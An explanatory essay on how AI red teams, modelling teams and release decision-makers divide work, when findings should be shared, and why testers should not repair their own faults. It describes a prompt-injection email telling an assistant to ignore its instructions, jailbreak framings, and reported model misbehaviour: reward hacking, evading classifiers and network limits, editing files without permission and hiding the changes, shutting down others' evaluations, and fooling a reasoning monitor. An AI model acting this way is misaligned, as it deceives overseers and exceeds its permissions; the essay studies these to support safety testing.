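# Sharing early safety findings with model developers, and who decides on release

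## Who tests, who repairs and who decides before a model is released

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to find harmful behaviour before other people find it. The people who do this, often with automated tools, are the red team. Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 article for Microsoft, traces the name to Cold War exercises in which the US Defense Department had red teams play the Soviets and blue teams play the United States and its allies. Cybersecurity specialists later borrowed the term for people who try to break or misuse a technology so that its makers can fix it first, and AI developers adopted it from them.

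A red team's work usually ends with a report. The modelling team trains and adjusts the model, and repairs it when a fault turns up. The release decision-maker is the person or body with authority to launch, delay, restrict or cancel the model. In a very small company one person might do all of these jobs, but large developers tend to split them up.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's AI Red Team as "tasked only with identifying risks", while product teams develop the repairs. At Google, specialist teams outside the model development team do the manual red teaming and pass high-level findings back to the model team, according to *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a document that accompanied one of the company's models. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) used the same wording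 three months earlier, which suggests a standing arrangement, although the text may simply have been reused. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

It is harder for outsiders to learn who decides on a release. Much of what the public knows about pre-release safety work comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards (Google and xAI call them model cards). Google DeepMind reports in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card that the model met its launch thresholds for child safety, which "expert teams" set. Launch thresholds are results, fixed in advance, that a model must reach before release. The card does not identify who approved the launch.

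### What a red team finds

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe what their team records about an attack: who is attacking, the steps they take, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the harm that follows. In their example, a scammer emails a user whose assistant summarises their messages. A hidden line in the email tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link, and the assistant does so. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate the instructions they are meant to follow from the text they are meant to process. The harm depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

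A single successful attempt is weak evidence, because these models can give different outputs to the same prompt. When Microsoft's testers probed an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt, such as one describing a secretary talking to a boss, 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A finding is therefore a documented, reproducible case of unwanted behaviour, with an estimate of how often it occurs and how much it matters. The red team may not make the whole estimate. Ray describes a separate measurement team at Microsoft that evaluates how much of a threat each issue from the red team is before other groups deal with it.

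Microsoft's red team plays not only attackers but also ordinary users, including people in distress, who might get a harmful answer from a chatbot without trying to. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who didn't seek it.

A benchmark puts the same questions to many models, so it can test only for harms that someone thought of before writing the questions. Red teamers can also look for harms that no test covers yet. Microsoft's red team, for example, once connected a language model to speech software to see whether the combination could run a voice scam from start to finish. Red teaming takes far more human effort than running a benchmark, and its results are harder to compare across models.

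A mitigation is any change that reduces a harm. Google (2026) builds some mitigations into the model through further training and adds others outside it, such as safety filters and extra instructions that apply under certain conditions. Monitoring and limits on who gets access are also mitigations. Some problems need repairs outside the model because retraining can't fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that an attacker could have used an outdated video component in one AI application to reach internal resources. The application's developers updated the component and moved it into an isolated environment.

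### From first training to public release

A language model begins with pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the purpose for one recent model as "to acquire language capabilities". The modelling team does nearly all the work at this stage, gathering and filtering the data and running the training. The red team has little to attack, since nobody has yet taught the model which requests to refuse, but it can plan its tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harms that could follow in the world and working backwards to the attacks that might cause them, taking into account what the model will be able to do. For example, the red team can skip attacks hidden in an encoding such as base64 if the model is small and cannot read it, though a larger model may need those tests. This is a good time for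 the release decision-maker to set launch thresholds, because there are no results yet to argue over.

Next comes post-training, which shapes how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives its aim as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Post-training also makes models more capable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A model may therefore become more dangerous while the modelling team is teaching it to refuse harmful requests, and a red team that tested it early cannot assume that its results still hold.

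Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls them snapshots. To assess catastrophic risks, Anthropic's staff evaluate several snapshots during training, then base their final determination on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Its testers also have a "helpful-only" version, which lacks safeguards. Other developers give outside evaluators access at this stage. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), third-party evaluators received "an early version of the checkpoint" and tested the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses.

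Each finding applies to a particular checkpoint, and anyone reading a red team's report should ask which one. The modelling team may since have fixed the fault, or introduced a new one while fixing something else. To deal with this, Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of a break-fix cycle, in which the red team attacked the models, others repaired them, and the red team attacked again.

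Next, the company's own staff start to use the model. A model that writes code and operates tools inside a company can do damage there. OpenAI learned this in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what changed. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether it respects restrictions and stays within its task) that could block its use, and then go through a period of restricted deployment. Someone at OpenAI therefore makes a kind of release decision well before the public one. Monitoring covers all use of the model with tools and alerts people who can stop the work.

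Internal use also reveals faults that red teamers were not looking for. While Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 5, the company caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. A red team would need a great many trials to encounter such rare behaviour by chance.

The red team's last task before public launch is to check the version that will ship. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described two sorts of testing in the days before Astra's release: rerunning earlier jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model past its training to refuse) and running new attacks with the company's latest automated attackers. The modelling team repairs what it still can, and the release decision-maker weighs the remaining problems. The decision-maker can approve or refuse the release, delay it, or restrict who gets access. OpenAI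 delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, then planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Anthropic released one model in two forms, with Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in some risky fields, for vetted users only.

Decision-makers often have to choose while the evidence is still unclear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests neither showed nor ruled out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

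The system card should let outsiders follow this reasoning, if it is published in time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card for it. A spokesperson said that Google had run both "development evaluations", which are used to improve a model, and "assurance evaluations", which are used to review it, before release. That may well be true, but without a model card readers had only the spokesperson's statement to rely on.

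Testing continues after launch. In the experience of Google Cloud's red team, most security problems with AI appear only once a developer builds the model into a product and lets it act. A model that can open a front door or read business documents gives an attacker far more targets than one that only answers questions.

### Using a finding to repair the model and to judge it

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot refuses to explain how to forge a medical prescription, but often explains it when the user claims to be writing a novel. The red team writes 100 prompts that use this claim, and 40 of them work, which is an attack success rate of 40 per cent. It gives all 100 to the modelling team, which trains the model to refuse them. The red team then runs the same prompts against the next checkpoint, and only one works.

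After the repair, the model may refuse to help with forged prescriptions however the user frames the request, or it may have learned only to refuse novelists, in which case a user who claims to teach pharmacy students would still succeed four times in ten. The fall from 40 to 1 is equally consistent with both explanations, because the modelling team trained the model on the same prompts that the red team used to measure the fall. The red team could use those prompts before the repair to learn how the model handled this sort of request, but the results now mostly show that the model learned what it was trained on.

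The red team could have kept 50 prompts to itself. It would then have had a cleaner test, but the modelling team would have had half as much material to learn from in fixing a known fault. The first problem throughout the process is that using a finding to repair a model makes it weaker evidence for judging that model. Break-fix cycles make this worse, since each round of repair may use up more of the red team's findings.

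OpenAI's published tests show the problem in practice. OpenAI used automated attackers to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and half the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. A model that had only memorised the attacks from its training should do worse on that half. The attackers had instructions to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score badly, and part of Astra's lead over them comes from the test's design.

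### Knowing about a fault without the power to stop a launch

The second problem is that the red teamer who finds a fault usually cannot stop the launch. Whoever found the prescription fault knows things that a summary may omit, such as how little effort the attack took, how detailed the forged document was and which similar attacks nobody had time to try. By the time the finding reaches the release decision-maker, who can stop the launch, it may be one line among many.

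There is a decent case for letting red teamers decide on release. They have seen the failure happen, and they don't usually answer for the launch date or the revenue that depends on it. A decision-maker may also be unable to check their account. Even specialists can struggle to assess a finding. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to call in subject experts in several operations because neither the red team nor a language model could assess how risky the output was. But this example also weakens the case, since it shows that the red team does not always know how bad its own finding is.

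The argument against letting any finding stop a launch is that a capable red team nearly always finds something, so no model would launch. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work for the claim that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Someone therefore has to ask how much effort the attack takes, how severe the harm would be and what other safeguards could stop it. The red team may have tested without those safeguards. OpenAI, for example, ran its jailbreak evaluations on the main model without the classifiers that protect it in production, so the results measure one layer of protection.

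Delaying a release can also do harm, and red teamers are no better placed than others to judge how much. OpenAI also wants defenders to have the cybersecurity skills that made Astra dangerous, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. And if every red-team report could halt a launch, the red team's colleagues might argue over the wording of a finding before they started to fix the problem.

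## When to share findings: what can still be changed at each stage

A red team that cannot stop a launch can still choose when to tell its colleagues what it has found. If the modelling team learns of the forged-prescription fault during post-training, it can add training examples and continue. In launch week, it can only put a filter in front of the model or leave the fault in, unless the release decision-maker agrees to wait. The red team does the same work in both cases, but reporting early gives its colleagues more and easier options.

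Interviews with practitioners suggest that testing tends to be concentrated just before release, though that may be changing at the largest companies. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that developers were investing in internal evaluations they could use throughout development rather than only before launch.

### How many repairs fit before launch

If a repair takes two weeks and a retest takes one, a full round takes three weeks. Dividing the weeks left before launch by three and rounding down gives the number of rounds available.

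| Weeks before launch when the finding arrives | Full rounds of repair and retest | Weeks left over |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

With eight weeks left before launch, the modelling team has time to try a repair, and to try another if the first fails. With two weeks left, the repair would be ready on launch day, untested.

The second round is worth having because a first repair can easily fail. In a hypothetical case where each repair has a 60 per cent chance of passing its retest, a second round raises the chance of fixing the fault from 60 to 84 per cent. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. It might be more likely to succeed, since the team has learned from the failure, or less likely, since the team has already used its best idea.

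A red team can waste a round without noticing if it delays sharing a finding. If it finds a fault eight weeks before launch and spends three weeks polishing a report, only one round remains. A rough note on the first day, with the prompts attached, would be more useful. Real schedules are also tighter than the table shows, because the modelling team may have to wait for the next training run and the decision-maker needs time to read the results. If the decision-maker wants them a week before launch, a finding that arrives three weeks before launch comes too late for even one full round.

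### Training data and rewards

A model is easiest to change before it is built. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming should begin at inception, when people can still ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through the design and the choice of data. In their view, companies that test only what they have already built miss the purpose of red teaming. At this early stage, however, a red team can offer only objections, which are easier to dismiss than reproducible faults.

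After pretraining, removing something from the data means pretraining the model again, which a developer is unlikely to do for one finding. But the choice of data does seem to affect how easily a model can be jailbroken. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small language models pretrained on 25 different datasets, gave them all the same safety training and attacked them with the same jailbreak prompts. The choice of data accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, though the interval is wide, from 12 to 70 per cent.

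Rewards are easier to change than pretraining data. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in set-ups called environments and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If the model can score well by cheating, it learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the company noticed problems early. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. The habit had spread from environments that mentioned a reviewer to tasks that didn't. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the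 environments and resumed training. It lost three days of training by doing so.

The company's account does not mention a red team, so the developers caught their own mistake. A red team's finding could lead to the same repair if it arrived while a clean checkpoint was only a few days old. Anthropic detected a tendency to reward hack in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training, when going back would have meant discarding far more work.

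A reward fault can go unnoticed long enough to affect several models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, and that also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers try not to reward or punish it, because doing so may teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Some of the monitors that might catch bad behaviour rely on reading that reasoning, so a filter added before launch would be a poor remedy.

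By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments in use while it rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after they were fixed. Reversing three days of training dealt with one set of bad habits, but repairing the process that let such faults through took about a month.

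### Post-training

Mythos Preview also shows what developers can still change once people are using a model. Anthropic gave its staff access to the first early version on 24 February 2026 and observed a few dozen significant incidents before publishing the system card six weeks later. One early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. A researcher asked another to end a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

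Anthropic adjusted the training at several points with these incidents in mind. Nearly all of the incidents, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. The company believes the final version is greatly improved but does not think the tendencies are completely gone. It urged outside users not to use the model in settings where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

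This is decent evidence that several weeks of post-training can reduce a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the worst behaviour has gone. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none from the final version. With a fault that rare, we would expect a long run of clean transcripts even if the repair had done nothing. To check, the red team would have to build a test that makes the behaviour more likely, which takes some of the same weeks as the repair.

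### Filters, monitoring and access

Developers can add filters and monitoring even when there is no time to retrain the model. These also help with faults that training has not removed. In fewer than 0.0002 per cent of monitored responses, both early checkpoints and the final version of Mythos Preview shared confidential material with Anthropic's employees by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic responded with classifiers and controls on network traffic.

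A company that builds a product on someone else's model may be able to change little beyond these outer layers. Microsoft was in this position when it learned of OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2022. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes Microsoft's account. More than 20 specialists, in fields including law, security and engineering, tested the raw model before Microsoft had added any mitigations of its own. They looked for as many ways the model could fail as possible, so that the company could start on early mitigations and know what to watch for in its products.

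The second round tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's first product to use GPT-4, while the company was still developing it. More than 50 specialists worked in weekly sprints. Each week they tested the highest-priority features and risks, recorded the results and worked with the measurement and mitigation teams so that those teams could use the findings to plan their next steps. The earlier work on the raw model had given the specialists a list of risks, but they found new ones in the product, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them.

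A weekly handover is a good arrangement because teams can start repairing faults before the final report is finished. But the account comes from Microsoft and does not include how many faults the teams repaired or how long the repairs took. It supports testing both the raw model and the product, but is much weaker evidence that the process made Bing Chat safe.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. It gave 41 of them access to early versions of the model and to mitigations still in development, so they could comment on a filter, for example, before its design was final.

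Filters also take time to build. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch attempts to escape them. It had to adapt the classifier for use in training so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

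A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model. When Anthropic later assessed these incidents, it tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event. They would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. They caught the others, and the company's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this sort of behaviour reliably. A modelling team that responds to a late finding by adding a monitor still needs to test the monitor against that finding.

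Limiting access takes the least technical work and can wait until the last stage. Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive work. Further training would have been an awkward remedy, since the partners wanted the same skill that made the model dangerous. Restricting access shuts out people who could have used the model safely, reduces the developer's revenue, and leaves the fault in place for those who do get the model.

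### What only a delay can fix

Some faults need more time than the schedule allows, either because the repair is slow or because nobody yet knows the cause. Nolan (September 2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents took unauthorised action on the internet. Anthropic had resumed most of its training by the end of August, but kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them by hand.

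A delay is also the only remedy when the right test does not exist. Anthropic admits that its auditing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It has since added such tests.

New tests on a model that is already released come too late to inform its launch, and they mostly benefit later models. In a simulated replica of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training environments account for some of the progress. It is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly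 stating that the environment was simulated.

A delay has to be long enough to fit another round of repair and retesting. In the example above, moving the launch back by one week turns two weeks into three, which is enough for a full round. Moving it back by two weeks when three remain gives five weeks, which is still only enough for one round. The decision-maker who grants those two extra weeks may feel cautious, but the modelling team cannot use them to complete a second repair and retest.

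### The case against sharing very early

One objection to early sharing is that the findings may no longer hold by launch, because the red team is attacking a model nobody will release. Outside testers have the same problem. Apollo Research, for example, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 that differed from the one Anthropic released. The modelling team may also spend time fixing a problem that the next stage of training would have removed anyway.

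False alarms are another drawback of sharing early. If a red team reports every odd output from a half-trained model, its colleagues will learn to skim the reports. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's training environments. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated monitors' flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't explain why the reviewers made these mistakes, but it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its systems more precise. A red team also has to limit false alarms while making sure that real problems aren't dismissed.

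I find the third objection the most serious, in that an early pass can give false comfort.

Anthropic delayed wide use of Mythos Preview by its staff for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen sets of checks in parallel. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour was found only later, in monitored use.

Anthropic says the review missed the problem partly because the automated tests struggled to imitate very long working sessions and the worst behaviour was rare. It adds that only a small group had access, which limited the variety of tasks, and that the 24-hour deadline led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. The company calls the review a coarse check and says it should have rehearsed on an even earlier checkpoint, but still thinks the review was worth doing. Treating the pass as final and watching the model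 less closely would have been harmful, and any company that reviews a model in stages, as OpenAI does, runs that risk at every stage.

It is still better to share a finding straight away than to withhold it. The red team can label it with the checkpoint it came from and repeat the test on the release candidate. With a label such as "early checkpoint, seen twice in 50 attempts", the modelling team can decide whether to start a repair or wait for the next checkpoint. The label also makes a false alarm less damaging, because the red team never claimed to be certain.

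### How far a finding carries over to a later checkpoint

How much retesting a new checkpoint needs depends partly on what has changed. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Chang and colleagues, who made 150 models with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each and measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They then compared the models in pairs.

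Two models that came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of their post-training examples failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation fell to 0.811 for two models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed.

Chang and colleagues also looked at which of 91 attack templates worked best on each model. The best template stayed the best in 67 per cent of pairs of models that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs that shared only the data. Even so, the prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another pretraining run only about 7 per cent less often. A red team should therefore keep its old attack data when the developer switches to a newly pretrained model, but search again for the new model's weakest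 point.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the paired models received the same post-training material. In a real project, checkpoints differ in their training, often because the modelling team is trying to block attacks that the red team reported. The figure of 0.984 is therefore probably too high for a checkpoint before and after a repair. A red team also cannot assume that a newer model resists attacks better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that resistance to automated attacks rose and then fell across three Anthropic models, although a change of attacking model may explain part of the fall.

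Automated tests are fairly easy to repeat on the release candidate, but months of expert work are hard to repeat, especially since the candidate may exist for only a short time before launch. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore gave its biology and chemistry experts, whose work took longer, an earlier checkpoint without safeguards. It ran automated tests on several checkpoints and judged from the scores that the earlier one was about as capable as the released model in the ways that mattered for risk.

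That is a sensible compromise for measuring what a model can do, but it works less well for measuring how a model behaves, because two checkpoints with similar scores on a biology test may differ in how readily they ignore an instruction. To find behaviour that appears only in long sessions, the red team has to run such sessions on the release candidate, and the schedule has to allow time for them.

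## Why red teamers do not repair the model themselves

Large developers usually have someone other than the red teamer repair a fault. This can look wasteful, because by the time red teamers report a fault, they have often spent days learning how it works. In the forged-prescription case, the red teamer already knows which excuses work on the model and could start writing training examples that afternoon. There are four main arguments for handing the repair over, and some have much better evidence than others.

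### Judging one's own repair

Suppose the red teamer writes the training examples, then tests the new checkpoint. In reply to one prompt, the model describes in general terms what a prescription contains. That could count as a refusal or as a partly successful attack. Someone who has worked on the repair for a week would like it to be a refusal, and may lean that way without noticing. They may also stop after 20 clean results, when a colleague who hadn't worked on the repair would have tried another 20.

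The best evidence comes from defences that researchers built and tested themselves, and others later attacked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hidden instructions like the one in the scammer's email). Most of the teams behind these defences had reported that almost no attacks worked, but against most of the 12, Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Against two of the defences, existing attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

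Lenient judging probably explains only part of this gap, perhaps a small part. Nasr and colleagues mainly blame weak tests. Developers of defences tend to reuse a fixed list of known attacks, or to run general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defence. The later testers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which took a similar approach to retesting several published defences, describes its test as harder than any the defences had originally faced and does not present the results as corrections. Researchers who set out to break defences also have a stake in the outcome, since a paper in which every defence survived would attract less attention.

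A study with a single tester helps to separate the effect of who runs a test from that of its contents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0 per cent on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8 per cent on new ones. The same person ran both parts of the test, so leniency can't explain the difference. Young suspects that the models had been trained on benchmark prompts. All ten did worse on the new prompts, but the gap for one of IBM's models was only 6.5 per cent.

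Developers can also test their own work well. The developers of Progent, a defence that controls which actions an AI agent may take, attacked it with methods adapted to its design and reported that it held up. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an independent repeat on a different model, in which attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time before the testers adapted them and 2.6 per cent afterwards. This roughly agrees with the developers' own result, which makes it a useful counterexample, but it is preliminary, comes from a sample of three and has not been peer reviewed.

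There is good evidence that developers' own tests often make a defence look much stronger than it is. Fondness for their own work is plausibly one cause, but these studies can't isolate its effect. The choice of attacks seems to matter a great deal, and an independent tester may be useful mainly because they have less reason to choose easy ones.

### Testing what the defence was built to stop

A red teamer who has trained a model to refuse requests from novelists, teachers and pharmacists will probably test it with those same roles. A colleague who has never seen the training examples might try a request from a nurse, or one in Portuguese.

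Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) heard a version of this argument when they interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it for *Organization Matters*. One of them, a university researcher, said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines, fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative.

Another participant, an outside expert on a government project, described the opposite mistake. A manager had told his team to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That meant trusting the old repairs without testing them, although any of them might have failed.

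These remarks come from two people, and the study can't establish how common either problem is. Ren and colleagues found their participants through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and their average age was 26. After two trial interviews, the remaining 15 averaged 46 minutes. Interviews like these are good for learning what can go wrong inside an organisation, which companies rarely publish, but they can't establish whether familiarity with a defence was the cause.

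A serious objection to keeping red teamers away from the defence is that knowing how it works makes their attacks stronger. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design. Nasr and colleagues could adapt their attacks only because they understood what they were attacking, and every result in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* comes from an attacker who knew the defence. A red team that knows nothing about a repair may miss a weakness that a determined outsider would find in a month.

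A red team can get some of both benefits by attacking the repaired model before and after reading a description of the repair. A tester who has read the modelling team's notes knows which attacks the repair should stop but, unlike the people who designed it, hasn't spent weeks deciding that those were the attacks that mattered.

### Time spent on repairs

A red team of six people with four weeks before launch has 24 person-weeks to attack the model. If two of them spend the four weeks on repairs, that falls by a third, to 16 person-weeks. Nobody can say which faults the team would have found in the lost time.

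A small red team loses a larger share of its capacity when one member moves to defence. Most of the participants who told Ren and colleagues the size of their red team worked in teams of 15 people or fewer. One described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, the defenders. Moving one red teamer to the blue team would have enlarged it by about 6 per cent and shrunk the red team by about 17 per cent. In another project, the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

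Spending testing hours on repairs would also distort the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer record how many harmful requests each red teamer gets the model to fulfil and how long that person spends evading its safeguards. The developer then estimates whether the effort would deter someone who wanted to do harm. If a tester logs 40 hours but spends 15 of them on repairs, the model will look harder to break than it is.

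Repairing the model takes red teamers away from attacking it, but handing over the repair doesn't always save time. A red teamer may need two days to explain a fault that they could have fixed in one with a small change to a filter. The case for handing it over is much stronger when the repair means further training, which takes weeks and needs skills that many red teamers don't have.

### Reasons to stop looking

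A tester who wants the launch to go ahead has a reason not to look too hard for faults. For example, a red teamer who owns shares in the company might find a hint of a serious fault on the last Friday before launch. They could spend the weekend investigating it, or they could just note it for later, and nobody would know that a more thorough search had been possible.

In their advice on setting up a red team, Clymer and colleagues worry that a developer's own employees may hold equity in the company and want to avoid interfering with a release, and that testers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. Their hypothetical developer therefore pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and pays members of the public only for requests they get the model to fulfil. The contractors should hold no equity in the developer and should not stand to gain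 substantially from the model's release. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others.

This advice is sensible, but it comes from a worked example about a hypothetical company, and Clymer and colleagues did not measure whether testers without shares find more faults. Some of the incentives could also backfire. A contractor who spends three weeks on a difficult new attack may look idle beside one who keeps repeating an easy attack, and dropping the first contractor would make the red team worse. Rules about shares are easier to apply to contractors than to employees, because many AI companies pay employees partly in shares.

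If a company pays red teamers a bonus for each successful attack, it has a strong reason to have someone else repair the model. A red teamer who also builds the repairs will earn another bonus when a repair is weak. Removing the bonus solves that problem but gives them less reason to look for faults in their own work. Both problems are easier to manage when one person attacks the model and another repairs it.

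The evidence that managers discourage red teamers is more direct. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software. Four described testing just before public release, when a serious finding is most likely to delay the launch. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

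Another interviewee described a test of weather-prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused sensors connected to the AI system, and made it produce reports of invented weather disasters. The leaders were pleased at first because they thought the invented reports might help promote the product on social media. When they understood the implications of the findings, they were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. He told the interviewers that the leaders "want the blue team to win," and that the blue team had no way to fix the flaw.

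Ren and colleagues report the red teamers' side of these events, and the managers might have described them differently. For example, if anyone relied on those sensors, there was a good reason to stop an attack that paused them. The accounts are still useful evidence that managers can pressure testers to stop looking even when the testers want to continue.

Both men were outsourced red teamers, so working outside the product team did not protect them. Having someone else repair the model prevents testers from becoming attached to a repair, but it does little about a manager or client who decides when testing ends.

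### How banks handle independence

Banks have a similar problem with the statistical models they use to estimate things like loan losses. The people who build such a model are badly placed to judge it, so banks have others validate it. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve recommended that validators generally be staff who were not responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in whether it passed.

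The Federal Reserve's current *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators in April, is looser. Sound practice under the guidance includes "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' position in the company, but the guidance still warns about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. Internal audit has a separate role and generally checks whether the whole process is rigorous, without repeating the development or validation.

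Banks do not have to follow this guidance, and it excludes generative AI. It is a statement of good practice, so it isn't evidence that independent validators find more errors. But the three conditions are useful for assessing a red team. The six junior red teamers facing 17 senior engineers were separate from the defenders and may well have been experts, but they can't have had much standing. A company could formally separate its red team from the engineers who repair the model and still ignore everything the red team found.

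AI developers have a reason to separate the people who test a model from those who change it more strictly than the Federal Reserve now recommends for banks. A bank can compare a model's predictions with what later happened, so an overly generous validation may be exposed when borrowers fail to repay. If a red teamer tests a repair too leniently, the missed attack may stay hidden until someone uses it, and a user who gets a forged prescription from a chatbot is unlikely to report it.

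### The case for doing both jobs

Many organisations merge the roles anyway. Three of the 17 people in the Chinese study were engineers who doubled as red teamers. One of them tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up. Her team divided the app into areas, attacked them, and worked out where and how to fix the problems. Another participant would research new threats in the morning, attack the system, analyse the results and send other departments suggestions for improvement.

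Ren and colleagues say both arrangements blur the boundary between attackers and defenders, but the second man only recommended repairs. The first arrangement raises most of the worries above.

Ren and colleagues attribute the merging partly to a shortage of resources and pressure to be efficient. A company with five engineers can't easily keep two of them away from repairs, especially if one is the only person who understands the system. The choice may be between having an engineer attack the product one day a week and having nobody attack it. An engineer who knows they tend to judge their own repairs leniently will still find more faults than if nobody looked.

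The need to keep adapting is another reason for joint work. If a red teamer sits with the modelling team and tries to break a draft repair on the day someone proposes it, the team can rule out the worst ideas within hours, without a whole round of repair and retest. This seems to be the best argument for joint work, and it would apply to large and small companies alike.

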